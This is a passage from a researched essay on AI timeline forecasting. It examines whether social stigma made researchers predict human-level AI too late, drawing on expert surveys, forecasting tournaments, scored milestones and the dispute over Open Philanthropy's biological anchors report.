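The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys used the usual definition of HLMI. New respondents in 2019 were asked about an easier standard, under which machines need only do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The easier standard did not produce a noticeably earlier forecast.

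These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the typical researcher was hiding a short timeline. In 2016, 2019 and 2022, researchers answering a private questionnaire put the chance of HLMI within roughly forty years at 50%. Older surveys do not show a hidden short timeline either. Zhang and colleagues know of 19 surveys about human-level AI, the first published in 1972. The combined date in every survey was after 2030, and most of the dates fell between 2035 and 2050. Since 2016, most have fallen between 2040 and 2070.

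A minority may have had much shorter timelines. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. These figures average everyone's probabilities, so 10% could mean that every respondent gave a 10% chance, or that a tenth were certain and the rest thought it impossible. Individual answers ranged widely, so the truth is somewhere in between. The respondents could include a few hundred researchers who expected HLMI within a decade, and the combined date of 2060 would not show whether they feared for their reputations.

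Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast date moved thirteen years earlier, after moving only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the rest. Researchers most likely changed their minds. If anonymity was working, they had no reason to hide their views in the earlier survey, so an easing of stigma should not have changed the answers much.

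Asking the same people twice is the best way to see whether they are changing their minds. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, received 84 replies, and could match 49 of them to earlier answers. The combined date for these 49 people moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, though with so few people only a very large shift would have been. Safety research had begun to gain some respectability in machine learning just before this period, but there is no sign that this made respondents more willing to give earlier dates.

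### Effects of wording

The dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Some respondents were asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could do any job better and more cheaply than people. Their combined date in the 2023 survey was 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI, although the two questions sound nearly equivalent, since a job is made up of tasks. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

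Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. In the questions on jobs, respondents first considered several occupations, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, and were asked to name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people of difficulties that "every task" did not bring to mind. Some may also have been thinking about when employers would replace people, although they were told to consider only whether employers could.

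A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023, respondents given fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

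Grace and colleagues calculated that date by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and taking the year in which the average reached 50%, so it is also not the middle respondent's answer. Zhang and colleagues combined the curves in another way, which changed the 2016 survey's result from 2061 to 2058. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting and combining the curves require judgment.

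Stigma is hard to detect by comparing a survey with what researchers say in public, because forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Suppose a professor tells a newspaper that human-level AI is fifty years away, while the professor's colleagues say thirty in an anonymous survey. Fear of ridicule could explain the gap, but an ordinary difference in wording can produce one nearly as large, and asking about jobs instead of tasks can produce one several times larger. The comparison would be informative only if the professor and the colleagues had answered exactly the same question.

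### Who takes part

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If researchers who find the subject silly are more likely to ignore the invitation, the survey will overstate how common short timelines are. Researchers who are tired of arguing for short timelines might also stay away, though this seems less likely.

The organizers tried to limit the problem. They wrote to every author they could find, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", offered $50 and sent several reminders. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few people quit when they saw what it was about. In 2024 the group gave people who declined a quick way to explain why. Only twelve did, too few out of tens of thousands to tell us much about the rest. Two of the twelve said that one of their reasons was to prevent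 the harm they expected such research to do.

People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia tended to expect HLMI sooner but were only 84% as likely as others to respond, which biases the survey's dates later. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that respondents had published less influential work on average than those who ignored the survey, and more often worked in universities. This is reassuring because less established academics are probably the most afraid to talk about AGI.

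Krueger met ridicule when talking about extinction, and in 2016 strangers at conferences would politely change the subject. The surveys suggest that many of the people who found such talk strange were not sure it was wrong. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. In 2023, the median chance of extinction or a similar permanent loss of human control was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

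But a respondent who writes "5%" may never have thought about the question before. In 2023, the median was still 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Like many of the researchers Gates interviewed, they seem to have formed an opinion on the spot, so they were probably not concealing a long-held worry. More than half of the respondents who were asked also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, so a researcher could assign a substantial probability to disaster and still dismiss those who warned of it.

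### Guesses about digital minds

A survey from early 2025 did find that researchers underestimated their peers' answers, though on a different question. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how likely it was that someone would create a digital mind, meaning a computer system capable of subjective experience, by 2040. They also asked them to guess the median answer in their own group of experts, and paid them partly according to the accuracy of their guesses.

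The AI research and policy experts guessed, on average, that their group's median was 32%, but it was 50%. The difference was statistically significant even though the group had only 18 people. Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may discourage people from expressing short timelines for digital minds, which would make such timelines seem rarer than they are. They also suggest that the survey may have attracted people with short timelines, and that participants did not allow for this in their guesses. The AI experts may also have thought they had special insight, or that other people were too conservative.

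| Group | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy and other sciences | 33% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 30% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 32% | 31.5% |

The other groups' results weaken the case for social pressure. In four of the five groups the average guess was between 30% and 33%, although the actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. People seem to have guessed about a third regardless of who their peers were. The philosophers' guesses were nearly right and the seven forecasters' were far too high, so the AI experts' error may reflect how unusual their group was. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through AI safety organizations and networks of people interested in digital minds, and the AI experts could easily have pictured a typical colleague as more skeptical than the people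 surveyed.

The question was about consciousness, and a researcher can expect human-level AI in five years while doubting that it will ever feel anything. Someone who openly discusses AGI might also be embarrassed to speculate about whether a computer can suffer. The result shows that experts can misjudge each other on a subject close to AGI, but it isn't evidence that they do so on AGI timelines.

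AI Impacts came closer to asking that question in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 671 respondents said how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% said a moderate amount and only 10% said a lot. The question did not ask which way they disagreed, so the 10% may include people who expected HLMI much later than they thought their colleagues did. The dates respondents gave varied so widely that some of the 44% must have misjudged either the typical researcher's view or how far their own was from it.

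### Surveys of 2025 and 2026

In early 2026, the 2023 survey was still the latest large survey of when researchers expect human-level AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

More recent surveys have mostly asked about other things. In a survey for the AAAI (2025) presidential panel's report, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (reported in Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). Similarly, 83% of NLP researchers rejected the strong claim about scaling in 2022. The two questions differ, but open skepticism about scaling in 2025 seems to have matched what many researchers privately believed. Researchers who doubt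 scaling may still expect AGI soon if they expect someone to find a better approach.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But a researcher can favor this because of present harms, without expecting human-level AI soon.

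The most recent estimate comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 to survey the same people repeatedly. The panel includes specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with about 15 minutes for the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the median date for AGI in the eighth round, held in April and May 2026, was 2050. AGI here meant AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

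The panel's date of 2050 doesn't show that experts have become more skeptical since 2023, when researchers gave 2047 for HLMI. The panel is a different group of people, and its standard requires the machine to beat top experts, though it also leaves out manual work, which might have led one to expect a date well before 2047. If the panelists are sincere, 2050 reflects what many well-informed people believed in the spring of 2026. Yet *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI experts' shorter-range forecasts had recently tended to predict slower progress than occurred.

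In one widely noticed result from the same panel, participants estimated that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of "rapid" progress best matched the state of AI. Readers could easily mistake this figure for the probability of rapid progress by 2030, and the institute corrected its wording after a reader complained, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Someone who thinks rapid progress is very likely, but expects fellow panelists to be slow to admit it, would give a low estimate.

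### The limits of anonymity

Anonymity protects respondents from colleagues, but not necessarily from the organizers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told participants that published data would not identify them, but that Katja Grace would control their data. In 2023 each invitation contained a private link. A nervous student would have had to trust Grace and her colleagues not to expose anyone, though they had no obvious reason to do so. Hundreds of respondents in 2023, including Yoshua Bengio, were happy to be thanked by name. They were evidently not embarrassed to have taken part, although the acknowledgment didn't disclose anyone's answers.

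Respondents can also slant their answers in anonymous surveys. Michael and colleagues advise reading their results as something between belief and "signaling behavior". An NLP researcher irritated by talk of AGI might have disagreed with a moderate statement to push back against the people promoting the idea, and one who thought the field was too dismissive might have agreed with it to push back against the skeptics. Asking researchers for a year leaves less room for this than asking whether they agree with a statement, but they can still name a late date to protest hype.

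Anonymity also cannot correct for views that people sincerely picked up from a field where others kept quiet. The dates near 2060 are good evidence that most respondents in 2016, 2019 and 2022 thought HLMI was decades away, but they don't show what those respondents would have thought if everyone had always spoken freely.

None of these surveys compared anonymous forecasts with signed ones. AI Impacts could do this fairly easily, because it already splits its respondents at random to test different wordings. It could tell half of them that it would publish their forecasts under their names. Some would then refuse to take part, which would complicate the comparison, but the number who did would be useful evidence of how much respondents feared being identified.

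## Whether forecasts ran late, and whether stigma explains it

If fear of ridicule made researchers forecast later dates, their forecasts should be later than those of people who had nothing to fear. Enough predictions about AI have now reached their target dates to make the comparison. Almost everyone expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred, including paid contestants and people with no career in AI. Several well-known predictions about robots, and about how quickly AI would change ordinary jobs, were too early.

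### Milestones in the researcher surveys

Besides HLMI, the AI Impacts surveys asked when machines would be able to do particular tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory chose to. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 answers for 32 tasks, and the 2023 survey added seven more. The table shows when some of these tasks would have a 50% chance of being feasible, according to the combined forecast.

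| Task | Survey | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not reached by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | Reached by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Not reached by February 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2016 | 2024 | Reached by February 2023 |
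| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2016 | 2026 | Not reached by February 2023, reached since |
| Turn a short video of a scene into one from another angle | 2016 | 2028 | Reached by February 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Almost certainly reached by 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Reached in September 2026 |

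Levermore (2023) judged that machines had managed 10 of the 32 original tasks by February 2023, while the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. He also calculated the researchers' Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Multiplying all their predicted waits by 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

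As of early 2023, the researchers' shorter-range forecasts were not late overall, and earlier dates would have made them less accurate. Progress had been faster than they expected in text and code and slower in games and robotics, and the errors roughly canceled out. Levermore warns that his judgments were partly subjective, and he thought the true number of completed tasks could be anywhere from 7 to 15. His check, made less than seven years after the survey, also could not show whether the forecasts for the 2050s were badly wrong.

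By 2026 it was clear that the forecasts about mathematics had run late. Researchers in 2016 expected the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, to stay ahead of AI until about 2050. In July 2026 several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the Putnam's counterpart for school students, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a forecaster checks their own predictions for the year. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open research questions in the preceding months. It is hard to believe that the best Putnam entrants could still beat such systems.

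The hardest mathematical task in the 2023 survey was for a machine to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and solve one without further human input. The researchers surveyed gave this even odds of happening within 27 years. Three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI did almost exactly this task. According to the company's account, which Willison quotes, it set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and about 88 hours later they had resolved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow by proving that the equations sometimes break down.

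Credit for the proof is disputed. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that two mathematicians had just rushed out work on crucial parts of the problem, and that one of them, Tristan Buckmaster, accused OpenAI of muscling in, which the company denied. If the agents did draw on that work, they had more human help than the survey question allowed. That would make the forecast slightly less wrong, but nobody in 2023 predicted that the last step would need a mathematician's hint.

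In 2016, researchers also expected that machines would not routinely choose and prove theorems worthy of the top journals until 2059. By 2023, Grace and colleagues reported that the expected date had moved to 2045. It is less certain that machines have reached this standard. *Hurtling through 2026* describes an online discussion, started by its author, in which several people doubted that AI agents could explain a result well enough to write the paper themselves.

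### Benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist, set up a more demanding test of forecasters. He commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would achieve on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, which his research group had created from mathematics contest problems. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind, who earn money for accurate probabilities, competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each question.

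When the contest began, the best system solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The contestants forecast 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*. Their forecast for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, was also too low. They predicted 57%, and the best system scored 68%. Progress was a little faster than they expected on recognizing actions in videos and a little slower on classifying images altered to fool the program.

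The size of the error on MATH was partly due to luck, because Google published its result on the day the forecasts fell due. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range contestants could give. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who worked without that limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the score in 2026 would be higher than the one Google achieved in 2022.

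In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The institute has now scored the 38 questions that have been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to do:

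| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters put the chance of an olympiad gold at about 1 in 43, and the specialists put it at about 1 in 12. General improvements in language models were behind all four misses, so the mistakes were not independent. Anyone who failed to foresee those improvements was bound to be wrong on every line of the table.

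AI has continued to surprise forecasters since the olympiad result. In August and September 2025, the institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI's agents produced their proof within a year. Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, and a quarter of the experts had put the chance at 50% or more by 2030.

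In April and May 2026 the panel considered a measure kept by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It tracks the length of software tasks that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

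### Forecasts that ran early

Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists is the best-known error in the other direction. He told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. People often misreport this as a prediction that AI would take all radiologists' jobs by 2021. The advice was bad, since nine years later there was no sign that the jobs were about to disappear. But Hinton was comparing programs with people at reading scans, and a program can become very good at that while leaving much of a radiologist's work undone.

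Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a shorter deadline. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months" and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code. If he meant all the code in the world, as the words suggest, the forecast had failed by September 2025. Some listeners thought he meant Anthropic's own code, because he had introduced the forecast with "what we are finding". That October he said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with, although he qualified this when his interviewer pressed him. Both readings are defensible, so the forecast shouldn't be scored as a simple hit or miss.

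Executives in the driverless-car industry made a similar mistake for years, promising that cars would soon drive themselves anywhere. A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. Even when a driverless car works, the company has to introduce it city by city and satisfy each regulator. Hinton and the car executives forecast changes to whole occupations, while the forecasts that ran late were mostly about whether a machine could pass a test.

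People with very short timelines have not consistently expected progress too early either. At the turn of 2025, 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, predicted how AI would develop over the coming year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecast was almost exactly right on a set of very hard mathematics problems (40%, against an actual 40.7%). It was too high on a test of fixing software bugs (88% against 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They also thought that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. Few of these people can have been embarrassed about predicting fast progress, yet they expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

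### Forecasters with no career at stake

Superforecasters earned their reputation by being right about elections, wars and epidemics. One who gave a 30% chance of an olympiad gold by 2025 would not have lost a supervisor's respect or a job in machine learning. Yet as a group they gave 2.3%, lower than the specialists' figure. The Hypermind contestants could earn money from a bold forecast that proved right, but their forecasts for MATH were much too late. In the 2025 panel, experts, superforecasters and members of the public all gave similar odds on the Millennium Prize problems.

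In a 2025 podcast, Nate Silver, who made his name predicting elections, said that AI would need another 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would take one or two. Neither man had a career in AI to protect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* used the exchange to introduce an update to ForecastBench, which compares people and AI systems on real-world questions. In 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The margins of error overlap and results may change as more questions are settled, but so far Cowen looks much closer.

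Stigma is therefore not needed to explain why forecasts about AI ran late, since people who could not have suffered from it made the same error, and often a larger one. The subject of these forecasts also makes stigma an unlikely cause. In 2009 the researchers Legg knew were afraid of being called cranks for writing about AGI, but guessing next year's score on a mathematics test is much more ordinary in a computer science department.

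This doesn't prove that stigma had no effect. Specialists know more about AI than superforecasters do, so they ought to have been more accurate, and we can't tell how much more accurate they would have been if they had felt free to report what they believed. An expert who privately thought AI had a 30% chance of winning olympiad gold but wrote down 9% would still have beaten the superforecasters.

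But a simpler explanation for the experts' advantage is that specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own field, which looks like foresight when the field is moving quickly. In the same tournament, specialists in climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were further off. They thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters said $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Over all the settled questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

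Some of Steinhardt's evidence fits the stigma theory better. In 2022 he argued that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind contestants. He had no recorded forecasts to prove it. But he had been surprised that the contestants expected a MATH score above 50% by 2025, and his students considered him more optimistic about progress than most researchers. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was far beyond what AI could do.

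Steinhardt changed his mind a year later. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he ranked the tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters, and both above the Hypermind contestants. He and Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, ranked highest. He explained that his earlier impression of experts came from hallway conversations, while in the tournament they had given formal probabilities, with a small financial reward for accuracy. He thought the extra effort probably made them more accurate, and that experts who bother to register forecasts may be better at forecasting.

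Fear of ridicule would produce the same pattern, because people have an audience when they talk in a hallway but not when they fill out a form. But the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because the hallway conversations and the tournament involved different people, and by the time the tournament ended everyone could see that AI scores on MATH had jumped from 7% to 50%.

A more difficult possibility is that outsiders adopted the error from researchers. A superforecaster with no technical training has to rely on what researchers appear to believe, and could accept a mistaken consensus as newcomers to the field can. Something like this may have happened with long-range forecasts. It is less plausible for the olympiad forecasts, because the superforecasters spent months hearing the specialists' arguments and still ended with lower odds than the specialists.

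In the 2016 survey, neither seniority nor citation count predicted a researcher's date for HLMI. If fear made researchers give later dates, one might expect junior researchers to give later dates than senior ones, though the survey was confidential, so they had less reason to be afraid. Where respondents had studied as undergraduates mattered far more. The combined forecast was 30 years for those from Asian universities and 74 for those from North American ones, even though many of those who had studied in Asia now worked elsewhere. Both groups had published at the same two conferences and could read the same papers. The gap suggests that people absorb expectations from those around them, and that this can happen even when there is no penalty for disagreeing.

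### Other reasons for the lateness

The most obvious alternative to stigma is that forecasters extrapolated from the past, which is usually sensible. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well because most of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. AI benchmark scores can rise quickly. A commenter on Steinhardt's post noted that scores on an earlier language test had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Forecasters who had looked at how quickly systems improve on new benchmarks, rather than at how badly they were doing on MATH, would have allowed for a jump.

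The field's early failures also encouraged caution. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* finds that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, in part because of those failures. Such caution can persist without anyone enforcing it, even after the conditions that justified it have changed.

Many forecasters also spent very little time on the question. The 2016 questionnaire took about 12 minutes. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were 95% confident that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, although Google had just reached 50%. They had evidently not noticed Google's result, and later raised their forecasts. Grace and colleagues say their respondents know about AI but have no unusual skill at forecasting. Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because Samotsvety was paid well to think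 carefully and its forecasts were still too slow.

Some of the relevant information was secret. One person who took part in both Steinhardt's contest and the tournament declined to answer the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before it became public. In a few cases, forecasters outside the AI companies were estimating when something would happen after it had already happened.

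Finally, as with HLMI, a question's wording can make forecasters seem to expect AI progress later than they do. In the panel's question about the Millennium Prize problems, many of the lower forecasts were based on the prize's rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication. A small group on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) still had a median of December 2035 about three months before OpenAI's proof, but their question required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. These forecasters may have been predicting how long mathematicians take to check and publish a proof as much as when AI could produce one.

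### Whether AGI has arrived

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive matter most to the argument about stigma, but they cannot be scored because people disagree about whether it has already arrived. *The AGI Inquisition* (Monroe, 2026) reports that after OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the world had "entered the age of AGI". Both had a commercial interest in the claim, since Altman was describing his own company's product and Huang's company sells the chips that such products run on.

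Monroe, who writes critically about the technology industry, doesn't believe them. He regards AGI as a marketing term and complains that people who ask for evidence are treated as heretics. He doesn't say what evidence would satisfy him, and he writes more about the industry's energy supplies than about what the new model can do. The definitions give a better reason for doubt. Proving theorems doesn't show that a system can wire a house, as HLMI would require, or match people at every typical cognitive task, as Legg's minimal AGI would. It is hard to show in a week of demonstrations that a system meets even the looser standard in OpenAI's charter.

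Forecasting organizations have tried to avoid the problem by naming a judge. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. For its 2026 question, the institute uses its own panel as the judge, and AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it has. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming that this happens before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The chance by 2050 is therefore only about 40%, and the date with even odds would be some years later. On this question too, the superforecasters, who have no career in AI, gave nearly the same answer as the experts. Their date was 2047, also with an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century.

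Having a judge decide the bet doesn't resolve the disagreement, and the forecast would reflect any reluctance among the panelists to say "AGI". Sarma and colleagues add that definitions explain only part of the dispute. People with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

If Altman and Huang are right, Legg's forecast of even odds by 2028 looks very good, and anyone who expected AGI in the second half of the century was decades late. If they are wrong, Legg's date has not yet arrived. Either way, the 2023 survey's 2047 date remains unresolved because it refers to HLMI rather than AGI.

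Accuracy on shorter-range questions is a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts will turn out to be right. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with their views about long-term risks. Among the 421 people who made predictions for 2025, those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have a long timeline because they doubt that the benchmarks measure progress toward human-level AI.

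## The dispute over Open Philanthropy's long timelines

Some people at Open Philanthropy were paid to think about when human-level AI would arrive, a question many machine-learning researchers had hardly considered. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker funded mainly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. For years it was the largest funder of work on the risks of advanced AI. Many of its staff belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and is unusually tolerant of strange ideas. If fear of looking odd led even them to forecast later dates, the stigma was more widespread than the surveys of researchers suggest.

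In 2016, Luke Muehlhauser did a short study for Open Philanthropy on what people knew about AI timelines. The same year, the organization's head, Holden Karnofsky, put the chance of extremely powerful AI before 2036 above 10%, and wrote that this belief was an important reason for making AI risk such a high priority.

### The biological anchors method

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report that forecast "transformative AI" by comparing computers with living things. Transformative AI is software that would change the world as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She took that to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, to 20% or 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. A machine could pass Legg's test for minimal AGI and still fall well short of that standard.

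Cotra measured the difficulty of building such a system by the number of arithmetic operations it would take to train it. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10^23. Nobody knew how many a transformative system would take, so she based her estimates on six analogies with biology. The table shows her middle estimate for each, assuming the techniques of 2020, and how long she thought researchers would need to halve it. Readers quoted the figures in replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a 2025 online discussion.

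| Analogy | Operations needed | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| What one human brain computes while growing up | 10^28 | 3.5 years |
| A network comparable to the brain, trained on short tasks | 10^31 | 3 years |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years |
| A network comparable to the brain, trained on medium-length tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years |
| A network comparable to the brain, trained on long tasks | 10^38 | 2 years |
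| Everything animal brains computed in the course of evolution | 10^41 | 2 years |

The highest estimate is ten trillion times the lowest. Cotra weighted the analogies and combined them into one probability distribution for the amount of computing required. She then projected how much algorithmic progress would reduce that requirement, how cheap computing would become, and how much developers would be willing to spend. For each future year, the model compares the amount of computing a developer could afford with the distribution. If 30% of the distribution lies below that amount, the model gives a 30% chance that transformative AI is affordable by that year.

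The draft report gave a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 explanation on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra's own median was about 2050, and people who later argued about the report tended to remember only that year. The draft stated that it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for setting rough limits.

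In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. This was partly because she changed her target to AI able to do most of the work of AI research, which she had come to think would be enough because it could quickly produce the rest. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and AI had improved faster than forecasters expected on some benchmarks. In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research to the model, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043.

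By 2026 Cotra had moved to METR and was still revising her forecasts. In January she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in Planned Obsolescence in March 2026, she reported that a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. She now guessed more than 100 hours by December. She gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all of AI research before the end of 2026, and thought this much more likely within three to five years.

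### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky had attacked the biological method in a long 2021 essay. One of his examples was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 had used biology to forecast that AI would arrive around 2010. That date was too early, so the method does not always err toward the late dates that would have suited a cautious funder.

Yudkowsky (2025) later wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists at Oxford had used invalid reasoning to reach bad views about the timing and danger of AI, and that these views had controlled funding. By his account, Open Philanthropy expected AGI in thirty years or more and put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or less. He recalled staff telling him in person that MIRI, the institute he co-founded, should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly these assumptions. He asked for any evidence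 to the contrary.

In the discussion he described the staff as very earnest people who had ended up with self-serving beliefs, and he did not accuse anyone of lying. He thought they had not realized how hard it is to keep one's forecasts from drifting toward what funders and friends like to hear. He would count only opinions from before ChatGPT, since naming an early date afterward took no courage. He wrote that by then "the weighted average of facial expressions on people you care about" was telling everyone to believe in a median before 2055.

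If he is right, the pressure changed what the staff believed. That makes the charge more serious than Legg's report of researchers who kept working on AGI but left it out of their papers.

MIRI had a stake in the dispute. According to one participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Open Philanthropy stated in a grant report that it could have given MIRI anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, but chose the lower figure because of the signal it would send. The same participant had heard a rumor that academics told Open Philanthropy that MIRI's people were cranks. The size of the grant is better evidence that Open Philanthropy considered its reputation when it gave money, but it could have done so without letting its reputation determine when it expected AGI.

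### Short timelines in private

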